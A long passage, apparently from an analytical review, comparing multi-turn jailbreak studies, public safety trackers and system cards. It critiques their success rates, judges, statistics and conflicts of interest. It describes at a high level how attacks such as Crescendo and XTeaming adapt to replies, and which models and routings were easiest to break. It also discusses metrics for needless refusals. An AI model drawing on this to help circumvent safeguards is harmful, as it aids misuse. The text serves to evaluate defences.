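The limit also does not count XTeaming's calls to its own models, and revising one message can take several. He and colleagues defend using only messages to the target as the main budget, because every attack needs them and companies can limit them or suspend the account that sends them. They report calls to the attacker model separately. In their tests, no attack that used an attacker model was the most efficient by both measures.

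### GPT-4o and GPT-5 under the same protocol

The framework also compares model generations more cleanly than the Tempest replication does, because it tests GPT-4o and GPT-5 with the same programs, attacker model, requests and judges.

| Attack | GPT-4o, original settings | GPT-5, original settings | GPT-4o, both controls | GPT-5, both controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoA | 92.5% | 81.1% | 44.7% | 11.3% |
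| XTeaming | 87.9% | 56.6% | 59.8% | 25.2% |
| FITD | 86.8% | 71.1% | 17.6% | 7.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 24.1% | 67.3% | 18.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 35.2% | 19.5% | 10.7% |

With both controls, Crescendo's success rate was 49 points lower on GPT-5 than on GPT-4o, and XTeaming's was 35 points lower. The other three attacks also had lower success rates on GPT-5, and every drop is larger than two standard errors. This is good evidence that GPT-5, as available to users, resisted these attacks better than GPT-4o did.

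How much safer GPT-5 appears than GPT-4o depends heavily on the measurement, and also on the kind of attack. Under its original settings, CoA succeeds 81.1% of the time on GPT-5 and 92.5% on GPT-4o, which makes GPT-5 look barely safer. Under the controls, CoA's rate on GPT-5 is a quarter of its rate on GPT-4o. In Kumarappan and Mujoo's test with fixed five-message conversations, the gap between the two models on illegal activities was only 15.5 points.

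The comparison doesn't show why GPT-5 did better. The cause could be safety training, reasoning, filters around the model that blocked some answers, or some combination. Zhang and colleagues list GPT-5 as running with reasoning enabled in their later tests, while GPT-4o answers directly.

A difference this large can't simply be attributed to a newer generation either. Llama-3-70B and Llama-3-8B are from the same generation, yet they differ by 17.6 points under Crescendo with both controls, and the larger model was easier to attack.

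Some of the GPT-5 rates don't match a whole number of successes out of 159. Crescendo's 18.3%, for example, fits 28 out of 153, which suggests a few behaviours were left out. Even if six missing behaviours were all successes, the rate would be only 21.4%, so this hardly affects the comparison.

An attacker could also succeed against GPT-5 more often than the controlled rates show. XTeaming satisfied all three judges on 25.2% of behaviours in ten interactions and on 37.7% with the larger budget.

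### The part that mattered most

To find out which parts of an attack matter, Zhang and colleagues started with Crescendo on GPT-4o and replaced one part at a time with the equivalent from another attack. They allowed up to 20 interactions. Prompt generation explained most of the variation in the success rate, which fell substantially when they replaced Crescendo's version. Refinement and flow control made a smaller difference.

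Crescendo and XTeaming, the two strongest attacks in the controlled test, generate each message based on the target's previous reply. The other three plan their messages in advance, though they can revise them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that responding to the target may explain the better results. That is plausible, but the five attacks differ in many other ways, and the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of this difference.

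The test also used only one target and one starting attack. It didn't try every combination, so a part that did poorly with Crescendo's other parts might do well with different ones. Zhang and colleagues had to simplify some attacks to make their parts fit together. For example, they left out one of FITD's two ways of recovering from a refusal. In Weng and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B, removing that method had lowered FITD's success rate from 98% to 79% or less.

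Zhang and colleagues also tested whether an attack needs a collection of different strategies. They ran Crescendo's generator up to 15 times with the same strategy and XTeaming's with a new strategy each time, keeping refinement and flow control the same. Crescendo's generator reached a high success rate within the first few runs, and XTeaming's eventually caught up. This suggests that much of the apparent benefit of varied strategies may come from repeated attempts. Ren and colleagues' results with more categories of actors have the same ambiguity.

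Zhang and colleagues also combined parts of two attacks into a new one, which outperformed both on 19 of 21 target models.

### How faithful the re-implementations are

All of these comparisons assume that the rewritten attacks work about as well as the originals. *Jailbreak Foundry*, the project that turns papers into runnable attacks, checks this by testing each attack with the original paper's target, settings and judge where possible, before running all 30 under common conditions. *MT-JailBench* doesn't report such a check, but other published rates on GPT-4o allow a rough one.

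| Attack | Earlier published rates on HarmBench requests | *MT-JailBench*, 50 interactions and own judge |
|---|---|---|
| XTeaming | 94.3% (Rahman and colleagues) | 87.9% |
| FITD | 84% (Weng and colleagues) | 86.8% |
| ActorBreaker | 84.5% (Ren and colleagues), 53% (Weng and colleagues) | 64.8% |
| Crescendo | 62.0% (Ren and colleagues), 46.0% (Rahman and colleagues) | 74.2% |
| CoA | 18.8% (Ren and colleagues), 17.5% (Rahman and colleagues), 1% (Weng and colleagues) | 92.5% |

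XTeaming's original settings are the closest to those in *MT-JailBench*. Rahman and colleagues also used Qwen-2.5-32B to write the messages, GPT-4o as judge and ten strategies, but they allowed seven turns instead of five and used GPT-4o for planning. The lower turn limit in *MT-JailBench* could account for the 6.4-point gap. On Llama-3-70B, the *MT-JailBench* version scored slightly higher than the original, at 89.9% against 84.9%.

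FITD's rate is also close to the original, at least when scored by its own judge. The original figure is uncertain because Weng and colleagues report 84% for HarmBench requests on GPT-4o in their results table but 90% in their text.

ActorBreaker looks weaker in Zhang and colleagues' test than in the original. Ren and colleagues reached 84.5% with three actors and up to five turns, whereas Zhang and colleagues reached 64.8% with five actors and the same turn limit. The gap was about 26 points on each of the two Llama 3 models. Ren and colleagues used GPT-4o as the attacker model, and Zhang and colleagues' attacker, Qwen-2.5-32B, may have written less effective conversations. The new code may also differ from the original in ways that weakened the attack. Weng and colleagues, who also tested the attack without having developed it, got an even lower rate. ActorBreaker's low position in the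 controlled ranking may therefore reflect this version more than the method. Running the same code with GPT-4o as the attacker would show how much of the gap comes from the attacker model.

For CoA, the discrepancy runs in the opposite direction and is far larger. Zhang and colleagues report 92.5%, while three other papers report between 1% and 18.8%. A lenient judge can't explain the whole gap, because Zhang and colleagues' version still scored 44.7% with ten interactions and three judges. The low figures aren't three independent checks either, since all twelve single-turn figures in Rahman and colleagues' table are identical to those in Ren and colleagues' paper, and some of the multi-turn baselines probably have the same source. Even so, the versions of CoA in these papers clearly performed differently, so a rate for "CoA" means little without the code and settings used.

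Crescendo's inventors did not publish a rate for GPT-4o in their main tests, but several teams have used the attack on Llama-3-8B. Zhang and colleagues got a success rate of 61.0% with the larger budget and 57.9% with the smaller one. Ren and colleagues had reported 60.0%, and Bullwinkel and colleagues, whose team includes two of the inventors, 64.2%. The match is partly luck because the requests and limits differed, but it shows that teams without the inventors can reach similar rates. The 13.3% that Novikova and colleagues measured on the same model therefore seems more likely to result from their settings, their judge or a weaker version of the attack than from the inventors' absence.

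## Fifteen closed models tested with single prompts and with conversations

*MT-JailBench* mainly compared attacks. A company choosing a model wants to compare models, and most of the safety scores it can find come from single prompts. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) asked whether such scores predict how well a model resists attacks in a conversation. Both work at Cisco, a networking company that also sells AI security software.

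The study covered 15 closed models, whose developers don't publish the weights, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each model received 2,006 single prompts, 30,090 in all. The multi-turn test had 6,986 "attacks" in 1,456 conversations, or about 466 attacks and 97 conversations per model. The table gives the attack success rates for ten of the models.

| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
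|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

The other five, three Claude models and two small versions of GPT-5.4, had multi-turn rates between 12.2 and 13.5%.

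The two tests rank the models differently. Amazon's Nova Micro did worst on single prompts, but in conversations Gemini 3 Pro had more than twice its attack success rate. The order also changes between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Shvartsman, in *Cisco Built an LLM Security Leaderboard*, quotes a combined score of 89.1 for the Mini, the average of its resistance in the two tests. Its multi-turn rate is 12.2%, so if the leaderboard used the same results, its single-turn rate must be about 9.6%. On that estimate, GPT-5.4 did better than the Mini on single prompts but worse in conversations.

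### What one success is counted over

Conley and Chang define the multi-turn rate as the share of attacks, not conversations, that succeeded, and the published figures confirm this. The exact rate for Grok with reasoning is 43.47%, which matches 203 successes in 467 attacks. No count over the 97 conversations could produce that rate, since 42 successes would give 43.30% and 43 would give 44.33%.

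It is less clear what counts as one attack. SC Media calls the 6,986 attacks "prompts", which would make each one a single message. Conley and Chang describe an attack as an interactive attempt in which the attacker can adapt across turns, which sounds more like a whole exchange. The whole-exchange reading fits the numbers better. An earlier Cisco study tried five strategies for each of 96 harmful aims, or 480 combinations, and most categories in the new study have five attacks per model. A "conversation" would then be a group of about five attempts at one aim. A rate of 88.3% would also be strange for single messages, since an attack that escalates gradually starts with messages that shouldn't draw a harmful response.

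The meaning of the rates depends heavily on the unit counted. Claude Opus 4.6's 16.2% is about 75 successes. The share of its conversations containing a success could be anywhere from about 16%, if the successes fell in as few conversations as possible, to 77%, if each fell in a different one.

It is also unclear who or what judged the answers. Conley and Chang took the verdicts from an existing Cisco dataset and didn't recheck them. They treat the mix of automated and human review, and how well the reviewers agreed, as outside the scope of their report. This is a serious omission in a study that ranks models, because a judge's errors can differ from one model to another.

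### How a model can do worse on single prompts

Nova Micro's attack success rate fell by more than half from single prompts to conversations, so the two tests must differ in something besides the number of turns. If each conversation had opened with one of the single-turn prompts and a success at any turn had counted, the multi-turn rate could hardly have been lower, because the first messages alone would have produced about the same rate as the single-turn test.

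The most obvious candidate is a difference in the requests. Cisco's blog post on the study says that every model faced the same prompt banks, which helps when comparing models, but neither the post nor the report says that the two tests used the same requests. The categories suggest that they didn't. In the single-turn test, the content types with the highest success rates were hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, while the multi-turn categories include murder, bomb threats and extracting a system's hidden instructions.

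In an invented example, a single-turn test has 60 mild requests and 40 severe ones. The model answers all the mild requests and none of the severe ones, so the attack success rate is 60%. A multi-turn test uses only severe requests, and the model answers a quarter of them. The overall success rate falls from 60% to 25%, even though conversations raised the rate for severe requests from zero to 25%.

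Cisco's team deliberately included prompts with high success rates, which could have a similar effect. If they found those prompts by attacking a particular model, the single-turn test would be unusually hard for that model and similar ones. In a conversation, by contrast, the attacker has to work out the messages along the way and may do it badly. The conversation history can also make a model more cautious, as a harmless opening question did in Jordan's experiment.

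The same differences affect the models whose rates rose. Conley and Chang describe GPT-5.4's change from 2.7% to 24.7% as a ninefold increase under multi-turn pressure, but some of the increase may come from different requests. Their design also can't separate the effect of more turns from the effect of more tries. The results support their narrower claim that a low score on this single-turn test doesn't guarantee a low score on the multi-turn one.

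### Which differences in rank are larger than chance

The report's confidence intervals treat every attack as an independent trial, but attacks in the same conversation probably tend to succeed or fail together, especially if they share an aim. If they always did, each model would have only 97 independent results, and the standard error would be 5.1 points for a rate of 50% and 3.2 points for a rate of 11%, about 2.2 times the error with 466 independent attacks. The true error is somewhere between these two cases.

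With the larger error, these differences hold up:

- Grok without reasoning had a higher rate than Gemini 3 Pro, by 2.7 standard errors.
- Gemini 3 Pro had a higher rate than each of the other 13, by at least 4.4 standard errors.
- GPT-5.4 had a higher rate than Claude Opus 4.5, by 2.5 standard errors, and than GPT-5.4 Mini, by 2.3.

The order of the eight models with the lowest rates is much less certain. Their rates range from 7.9 to 16.2%, and the highest and lowest differ by only 1.8 standard errors, so Nova 2 Lite's first place could be due to chance. GPT-5.4's rate is 1.5 standard errors above Claude Opus 4.6's, which could also be due to chance, although the gap would be more than three standard errors if all the attacks were independent. Because 15 models make 105 pairs, a few gaps of two standard errors would appear even if all the models were equally resistant.

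The single-turn rates are much more precise than the multi-turn rates, with an error of at most 1.1 points. Nova Micro and Gemini 3 Pro swap order between the two tests, and the gap between them in each test is far too large to be due to chance.

Conley and Chang present the results as the behaviour of models without extra safeguards. But in their post launching Cisco's public leaderboard, Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley concede that some cloud providers apply filters that testers can't switch off. An especially low rate may therefore be partly due to a filter.

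### Grok with and without reasoning

Cisco tested Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off and on. Turning reasoning on lowered the multi-turn attack success rate from 88.3% to 43.5% and the single-turn rate from 34.2% to 24.0%. Infosecurity Magazine reported that reasoning made Grok much more vulnerable, but Cisco's report clearly shows the reverse. SC Media and SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe from multi-turn* (2026) both describe the effect correctly.

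The 45-point difference is more than seven standard errors, even with only 97 independent results. It is better evidence about the effect of reasoning than the Kimi K2 pair in Young's replication, because Conley and Chang describe the two configurations as the same model with one setting changed. However, the result covers only one model, and outsiders can't confirm that xAI changes nothing else when a customer turns reasoning on. The judge might also treat answers differently when they are written after reasoning.

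Conley and Chang recommend that developers publish how such settings affect safety. The recommendation applies to their own table too, because their list of models gives a reasoning setting only for Grok. Claude Opus 4.6 can also run with different amounts of reasoning, so its 16.2% may not hold at every setting.

### The earlier study of open-weight models

Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, had run a similar pair of tests on eight open-weight models. They sent each model 1,024 single prompts drawn at random from Cisco's private database. For the conversations, they used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo as both attacker and judge.

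| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 22.0% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.7% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.7% | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% |
| Phi-4 | 6.4% | 54.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.4% | 48.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 6.4% | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.3% | 25.9% |

All eight had higher rates in conversations. The abstract describes the increase as 2 to 10 times, but in these figures it ranges from 1.7 times for Gemma to 8.5 times for Phi-4.

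It is also unclear here what was counted as one case. Chang and colleagues say they counted success per conversation and ran 499 conversations across all the models, which would be about 62 each. But Llama's exact rate is 87.02%, which requires at least 131 cases. Running 499 conversations per model wouldn't give that rate either, since the nearest possible rates would be 86.97% and 87.17%.

The average multi-turn rate was 64.2% for the open models and 27.5% for the closed ones. These averages don't establish that closed models are safer, because no model was in both studies, the single-turn test had changed, and Conley and Chang don't say whether GPT-3.5 Turbo still wrote and judged the attacks. Young's modified version of Tempest succeeded on 78% of behaviours with GPT-OSS 20B and 99% with DeepSeek V3.1, both well above Cisco's rates for the same models, so differences in method could account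 for much of the gap.

Chang and colleagues attributed the small gap for Gemma to Google's emphasis on safety, and the large gaps for Llama and Qwen to their developers' emphasis on capability. The later study weakens this explanation, because Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the widest gap of all 15 closed models, at 55 points. Gemma 3 1B is also very small, and may have been too weak to give some of the answers the attacker wanted.

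### Cisco's interest in the result, and what a repeat would need

Cisco concludes in its blog post that if no model is safe in a long conversation, protection has to come from outside the model, through guardrails and monitoring. It also says the findings will inform its own product, AI Defense, and a later Cisco sales post cites the 15-model study to promote that product. Cisco therefore benefits when buyers believe that models need outside protection. But the study didn't test any guardrails, so it gives no evidence of how much AI Defense would help. Chang told Help Net Security that guardrails reduce the risk but don't remove it.

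Cisco also has a commercial link to one of the companies it tested. In *Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic's Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming*, Chang and Varakantam (November 2026) announced that an Anthropic model would help write the attacks in Cisco's testing product. The announcement came more than five months after the report. Nothing suggests that the link influenced Claude's low rates, but it is still a reason to want someone else to repeat the test.

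Nobody outside Cisco can currently re-run these tests. Doing so would require both sets of requests, the attacker model and judge with their instructions, the turn limit, and the exact version and settings of each target. Chang and colleagues named their attacker and judge but warned that repeating their runs might not be straightforward or give identical results. Conley and Chang disclose less about their attacker and judge.

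A much smaller release, a file with one row per attack, would answer several of the questions above without publishing any harmful text. Each row would give the model, the conversation, a code for the request, the number of turns and the verdict. Anyone could then calculate the rate per conversation and the correct sampling error, and check whether the two tests shared any requests. To check the judge as well, independent reviewers would need to read a sample of the replies.

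### The proposed release thresholds

Conley and Chang propose three rules for organisations that release or deploy models, including publishing the success rate for each family of attack strategies with every new model. This is sensible, because within each family the most and least vulnerable models were 80 to 89 points apart, and an average can hide a weakness to one family. Companies would still need to state the unit and judge they used for their rates to be comparable.

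Another rule would hold back a release for review if its success rate rose by more than three points on any of six slices of the single-turn test, namely the three prompt techniques and the three content types with the highest rates. They chose three points because it is larger than the widest confidence interval for a single-turn rate, which is 2.1 points either way. That interval comes from all 2,006 prompts, and a slice has far fewer. On a slice of 100 prompts with a true rate of 30%, the difference between two releases has a standard error of

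sqrt(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 100) = 0.065

or 6.5 points. An unchanged model would then exceed the threshold about a third of the time on each slice, and about 90% of the time on at least one of six independent slices. Using the same prompts for both releases would reduce the error, but the threshold should depend on the size of the slice.

The last rule sends a model for manual review if its single-turn and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 points in either direction. It applies to eight of the 15 models, including Nova 2 Lite, which had the lowest multi-turn rate. It would not send a model for review if that model failed 90% of both tests. GPT-5.2 has a gap of 18.8 points and Claude Opus 4.6 has a gap of 12.6, so only GPT-5.2 is sent for review, but both gaps are within one standard error of 15 if there are only 97 independent results.

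A false alarm does little harm if it leads only to a manual review, so the rule may be useful for choosing which models to examine more closely. But the gap depends on which requests went into each test, and Cisco could change it by swapping in easier single prompts. Setting a separate limit for each rate would flag the model that fails both tests, and wouldn't penalise a model for doing better in conversations.

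## Public trackers that test each new model

Most of the studies described above tested a set of models once. A public tracker applies the same protocol to each new model, so readers can compare that model with its rivals and with earlier releases. Three organisations outside the large AI developers published such comparisons in 2026: Gray Swan, which sells AI security products; FAR.AI, a research nonprofit; and Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has also published how much work its experts needed to break successive models. Depending on the programme, the result is a success rate, a sum of money, a combined score or a number of hours.

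### The chance of a break in one attempt

Two of the 17 benchmarks in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measure how well a model's safeguards hold when someone seeks help with chemical or biological weapons. Each covers 54 models and uses both single-turn and multi-turn attacks. The published figure is the chance of a break within one attempt, which makes it an ASR@1. Three of the newest reports give these rates:

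| Model | Report date | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 17 November 2026 | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 17 November 2026 | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 18 November 2026 | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Neon's rate is about four times Astra's for chemical weapons and twice Astra's for biological ones. All the rates are low, but a real attacker can try more than once. An attacker who made fifty independent attempts at each chemical request would succeed on up to about half of them with Astra and 95% with Neon. These shares would be lower if some requests are harder than others. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which retells a TechCrunch report, Gray Swan found that chemical and biological safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

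The headline rate also combines single-turn and multi-turn attacks, which can hide a gap between the two as large as the one Conley and Chang found for GPT-5.4. A developer could lower this rate by fixing only the single-turn failures.

Gray Swan gets its attacks from public contests, in which people win prizes for breaking models whose names they don't know. From 16 to 27 November 2026, contestants sent 5.7 million messages and broke models 157,308 times. Gray Swan counts every user message as an attempt, so the overall break rate was 2.8%. Of the 4,508 contestants, 1,179 (26%) broke at least one model. The break rate per message ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

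These contest rates can't be compared with the benchmark rates, even though Gray Swan uses the word "attempt" for both, because a multi-turn attack needs several messages to succeed.

Contestants can adapt their attacks to the model they are targeting. A benchmark that reuses attacks from earlier contests relies at least partly on attacks that weren't adapted to the new model, so its attack success rates are lower bounds on what adaptive attackers could achieve.

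### The price of a reusable jailbreak

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), FAR.AI uses its own automated toolkit to estimate how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. It defines a universal jailbreak as an attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as cyber attacks.

FAR.AI based its ranking on 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models, according to its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026).

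| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | 63 (6.3%) | 18 (1.8%) | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | 385 (77.0%) | 231 (46.2%) | 0 |
| Estimated cost of finding one | $58 | $278 | over $14,200 |

How robust Gemini 3.1 Pro looks depends on the measure. It looks fairly robust against random attacks, more than 98% of which fell short of the standard, but weak against attacks assembled by experts, nearly half of which met it. Measured by cost, the model is barely protected, because $278 is little money for anyone with a serious plan to cause harm.

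The gap between two models also depends on how it is measured. Grok's rate is 3.5 times Gemini's with random attacks and 1.7 times Gemini's with expert-guided ones. Breaking Gemini costs 4.8 times as much as breaking Grok.

Measuring the hours an attacker needs would give yet another result. About one random attack in 56 was a universal jailbreak for Gemini. If each attack took ten minutes to test, an attacker who tested them one after another would need about nine hours on average, while one who tested them all at the same time could finish in ten minutes with the same cost and success rate.

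The cost of an attack depends on what the attacker wants. FAR.AI puts it at $58 for an attack on Grok that worked across every domain it tested, and $24 for the cyber domain alone. These figures presumably include what developers charge for queries. If so, higher query prices would make a model look safer even if its safeguards had not changed.

FAR.AI found no successful attacks on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it can only give a minimum cost. If $14,200 is roughly what 1,000 unsuccessful random attacks cost, that minimum is less certain than it looks. A model on which 0.3% of such attacks succeed would still produce no successes in 1,000 tries about 5% of the time. An attacker would need about 333 tries on average to succeed, costing roughly $4,700. That is still 17 times the figure for Gemini, so the ranking doesn't depend on this uncertainty.

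FAR.AI warns that the two models held up only against the attacks it ran, and that it withheld some attacks. Its announcement also doesn't separate single-message attacks from multi-turn ones. The result is good evidence of a large difference in safeguards, but not specifically in resistance to multi-turn attacks.

### Hours of expert work

Skilled people may find attacks that a standard toolkit misses. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. The times were apparently about ten minutes and seven hours, according to *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Davies, the head of the institute's red team.

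A search for a jailbreak can end early by luck, so a single search time per model is a noisy measurement. If two models were equally hard to break, with the same chance of success in every minute, the newer one would still take at least 42 times as long to break as the older one in about one of every 43 pairs of searches. Chance is an unlikely explanation for this pair, unless the institute chose it as the most striking of many.

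The improvement was uneven. Davies reports that breaking the safeguards took five hours for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content, and that models with open weights were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. The institute's team broke every system it tested. More capable models weren't much more resistant, as capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes the gains to engineering investment instead.

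In May 2026, the same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The earlier figure of seven hours doesn't establish a decline, because the requests may have been of different kinds and the two figures may concern different developers.

The attackers had also changed, and Davies stresses that attackers improve along with defenders. If a team becomes twice as fast but still needs seven hours to break a new model, that model must be harder to break than its predecessor. The team could measure its own progress by attacking an old model again, but it would already know that model's weaknesses. A second team with the same tools and no experience with the old model would provide a fairer measurement.

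A high price on FAR.AI's scale offers limited reassurance, because it is the cost of finding a jailbreak with FAR.AI's toolkit, and for some models a skilled person may be cheaper. At an assumed $200 an hour, six hours of expert work would cost $1,200, less than a tenth of the $14,200 minimum for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures don't contradict each other, since they probably concern different OpenAI models and different standards of success.

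### Counting needless refusals

A model that refused every request would rank first on every measure above. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026) introduces a Safety Index that also counts the harmless requests a model declines. Four of the index's five evaluations adapt public tests, and Artificial Analysis developed the fifth to check whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques.

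*FORTRESS*, a public test by Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, shows why both harmful answers and needless refusals matter. It has 1,010 adversarial prompts, each with a harmless counterpart, and an automated judge scored the answers against four to seven yes-or-no questions per prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a lower risk score than Gemini 2.5 Pro (14.1 out of 100, compared with 66.3), but a higher score for needless refusals (21.8, compared with 1.4).

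Artificial Analysis combines the refusal rate on harmful requests and the compliance rate on harmless ones into one score, and gives refusals more weight. The weights can decide which model ranks higher. In an invented example, model A refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 85% and answers 95%. With equal weights, B leads by 90.0 to 82.5. If refusals count for three quarters of the score, A leads by 88.8 to 87.5. For a reader who cares mainly about jailbreaks, the separate refusal rate is more useful than the combined score.

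The index covers harms that almost everyone condemns, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, and leaves out subjects where the right answer is a matter of judgment. This should avoid much of the problem with *JailbreakRadar*, where many of the requests broke no rule. Artificial Analysis plans to add more sophisticated adversarial techniques in later versions, so a good score now is weak evidence of how a model would behave in a long, adaptive conversation.

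The tracker's testers reach closed models through the developers' services but run open models locally, without safety classifiers. This is realistic, because an attacker can do the same. But the ranking then compares complete systems from some companies with models alone from others, so a closed model's lead may come from its safety classifiers.

### What developers find in their own models

Developers also run their own tests and publish the results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports separate evaluations for static jailbreaks, whose text doesn't change, and multi-turn ones. This is more useful than one combined rate because readers can follow each kind of attack from release to release.

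They can do so only if the developer keeps publishing both multi-turn and static jailbreak results. In October, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) included a section on multi-turn jailbreaks but no separate one on static jailbreaks.

In its card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI says it adjusted both models' refusals for high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". The blogger thezvi quotes this passage in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the card. He credits OpenAI with reporting the problem plainly and describes it as only partly mitigated.

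Outside testers saw something similar. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test of whether models refuse requests for help with evading biological screening. SecureBio received several versions with the same underlying model and different safeguards:

- GPT-6 Astra, the earlier flagship, had shown refusals of its own in a pre-release version without the external biological classifiers.
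- An early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, also without those classifiers, rarely refused.
- After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version, which refused every request in the test.
- Every version with the full production safeguards refused throughout.

Someone who tested only the product would have seen no change between the two flagships. Someone who tested without the classifiers would have seen a sharp decline in late October and a full recovery in November, before the public release on the 17th. SecureBio tested refusals, not multi-turn attacks, but the same problem affects any tracker, because a model's name doesn't identify the safeguards around it or even the version of its refusal training.

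OpenAI's regression is also a reason not to treat UK AISI's 40-fold improvement as a general trend. Other changes to a model can make it less resistant to attacks, so developers have to test each new version.

### Who pays and who judges

Independent evaluators often depend on the companies they evaluate. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an imbalance of power between them and potential conflicts of interest, with no uniform rules for handling either.

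Gray Swan has the clearest conflict of interest. In its funding announcement, Gray Swan (2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of its services and says that developers have built its benchmarks into their safety testing before release. It had just raised $40 million, partly to deepen those relationships. According to iAfrica, Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. But developers who use the tracker's benchmarks, or similar ones, before release can tune a model until it does well, even if nobody intends to cheat.

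The company also seems to rank one of its own products. In December 2026 it added prompt-injection results for a version of Nvidia's Nemotron that it labels "Gray Swan Cygnet".

There is more detail about the judging of one earlier contest, a 2025 competition to break AI agents, which UK AISI sponsored. Gray Swan (2025) used automated judges and allowed manual appeals. The contest recorded 62,000 breaks in 1.8 million attempts, a rate of 3.4%. Contestants have a reason to appeal when the judge misses a success but not when it wrongly awards them one, so a process like this may correct missed successes and leave false ones in the count.

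FAR.AI, a nonprofit, does not name the judge or a funder for the leaderboard in its announcement. UK AISI is a taxpayer-funded government body with no product to sell, but it needs developers' cooperation to test models before release.

Artificial Analysis launched its index alongside a list of risks that it developed with Nvidia and Microsoft. It says its industry partners, who include Cisco, Scale AI and Gray Swan, identified the harms that concern them most. Gray Swan uses the same five areas for the general risks in its own tracker. Agreement between the index and the tracker would therefore be weaker evidence than agreement between testers who had worked separately.

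### Why results stop being comparable

Developers can train against a tracker that uses the same requests and attacks every year, even though a fixed set seems ideal for measuring progress. Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness* leaderboard illustrates this risk. Ten full-time red teamers wrote 1,000 single-turn prompts for it, and Scale ranked models by how many seriously harmful answers they gave.

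Scale tried to avoid favouring any model, and the writers wrote 91.5% of the prompts without targeting a particular one. But they had practised mostly on Llama-2-13B-Chat, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Scale acknowledged that these models' training data might have included the team's earlier attacks, which would improve their scores, and that the team knew the models' weaknesses, which would have the opposite effect. Scale marked the leaderboard as deprecated in January 2025, so it offers no comparison with today's models.

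Publishing test items makes the problem worse. Knight and colleagues released 500 of their 1,010 prompts, and anyone training a model can now include them in the training data. A large gap between a model's results on the public and private prompts would be a warning sign of such training, provided the two sets are equally difficult.

Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private for this reason, so outsiders can't check whether the requests break any rule or whether the judge scored the answers correctly. The items also aren't fully private, because testing a closed model requires sending them to its developer. Unless the developer agrees not to keep them, it may have a copy after the first run.

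New attacks solve the training problem, but scores on the new set cannot be compared directly with scores on the old one. Suppose the attacks in the old set succeed against model A 10% of the time. The tracker then introduces a harder set, whose attacks succeed 20% of the time against A and 15% of the time against its successor, B. Anyone who compares the published 10% for A with the 15% for B will conclude that the newer model is weaker, although B did better on the only set that both models faced.

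The remedy is to run some older models on every new version of the test. Once a developer retires a hosted model, however, nobody outside the company can run it. Open-weight models don't have this drawback, so a tracker could keep a few as permanent reference points. But attacks that become more effective against an open model may not improve equally against a closed one.

Hosted models can also change while their names stay the same. OpenAI announced its October update to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna and published new test results, so a tracker could list the updated models as new entries. But providers may change a filter outside the model without announcing it.

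A chat product can switch models during a test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Models Caught Handing Out Weapons Instructions* reports that NBC News failed to jailbreak GPT-5 in all 20 of its tests in 2025. But once a user reached a usage limit, ChatGPT sometimes passed queries to the smaller GPT-5 mini, which was jailbroken in 49% of attempts. Long conversations use up such limits faster, so a multi-turn test of "ChatGPT" could begin with one model and end with another. Twenty failures are also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14% against GPT-5.

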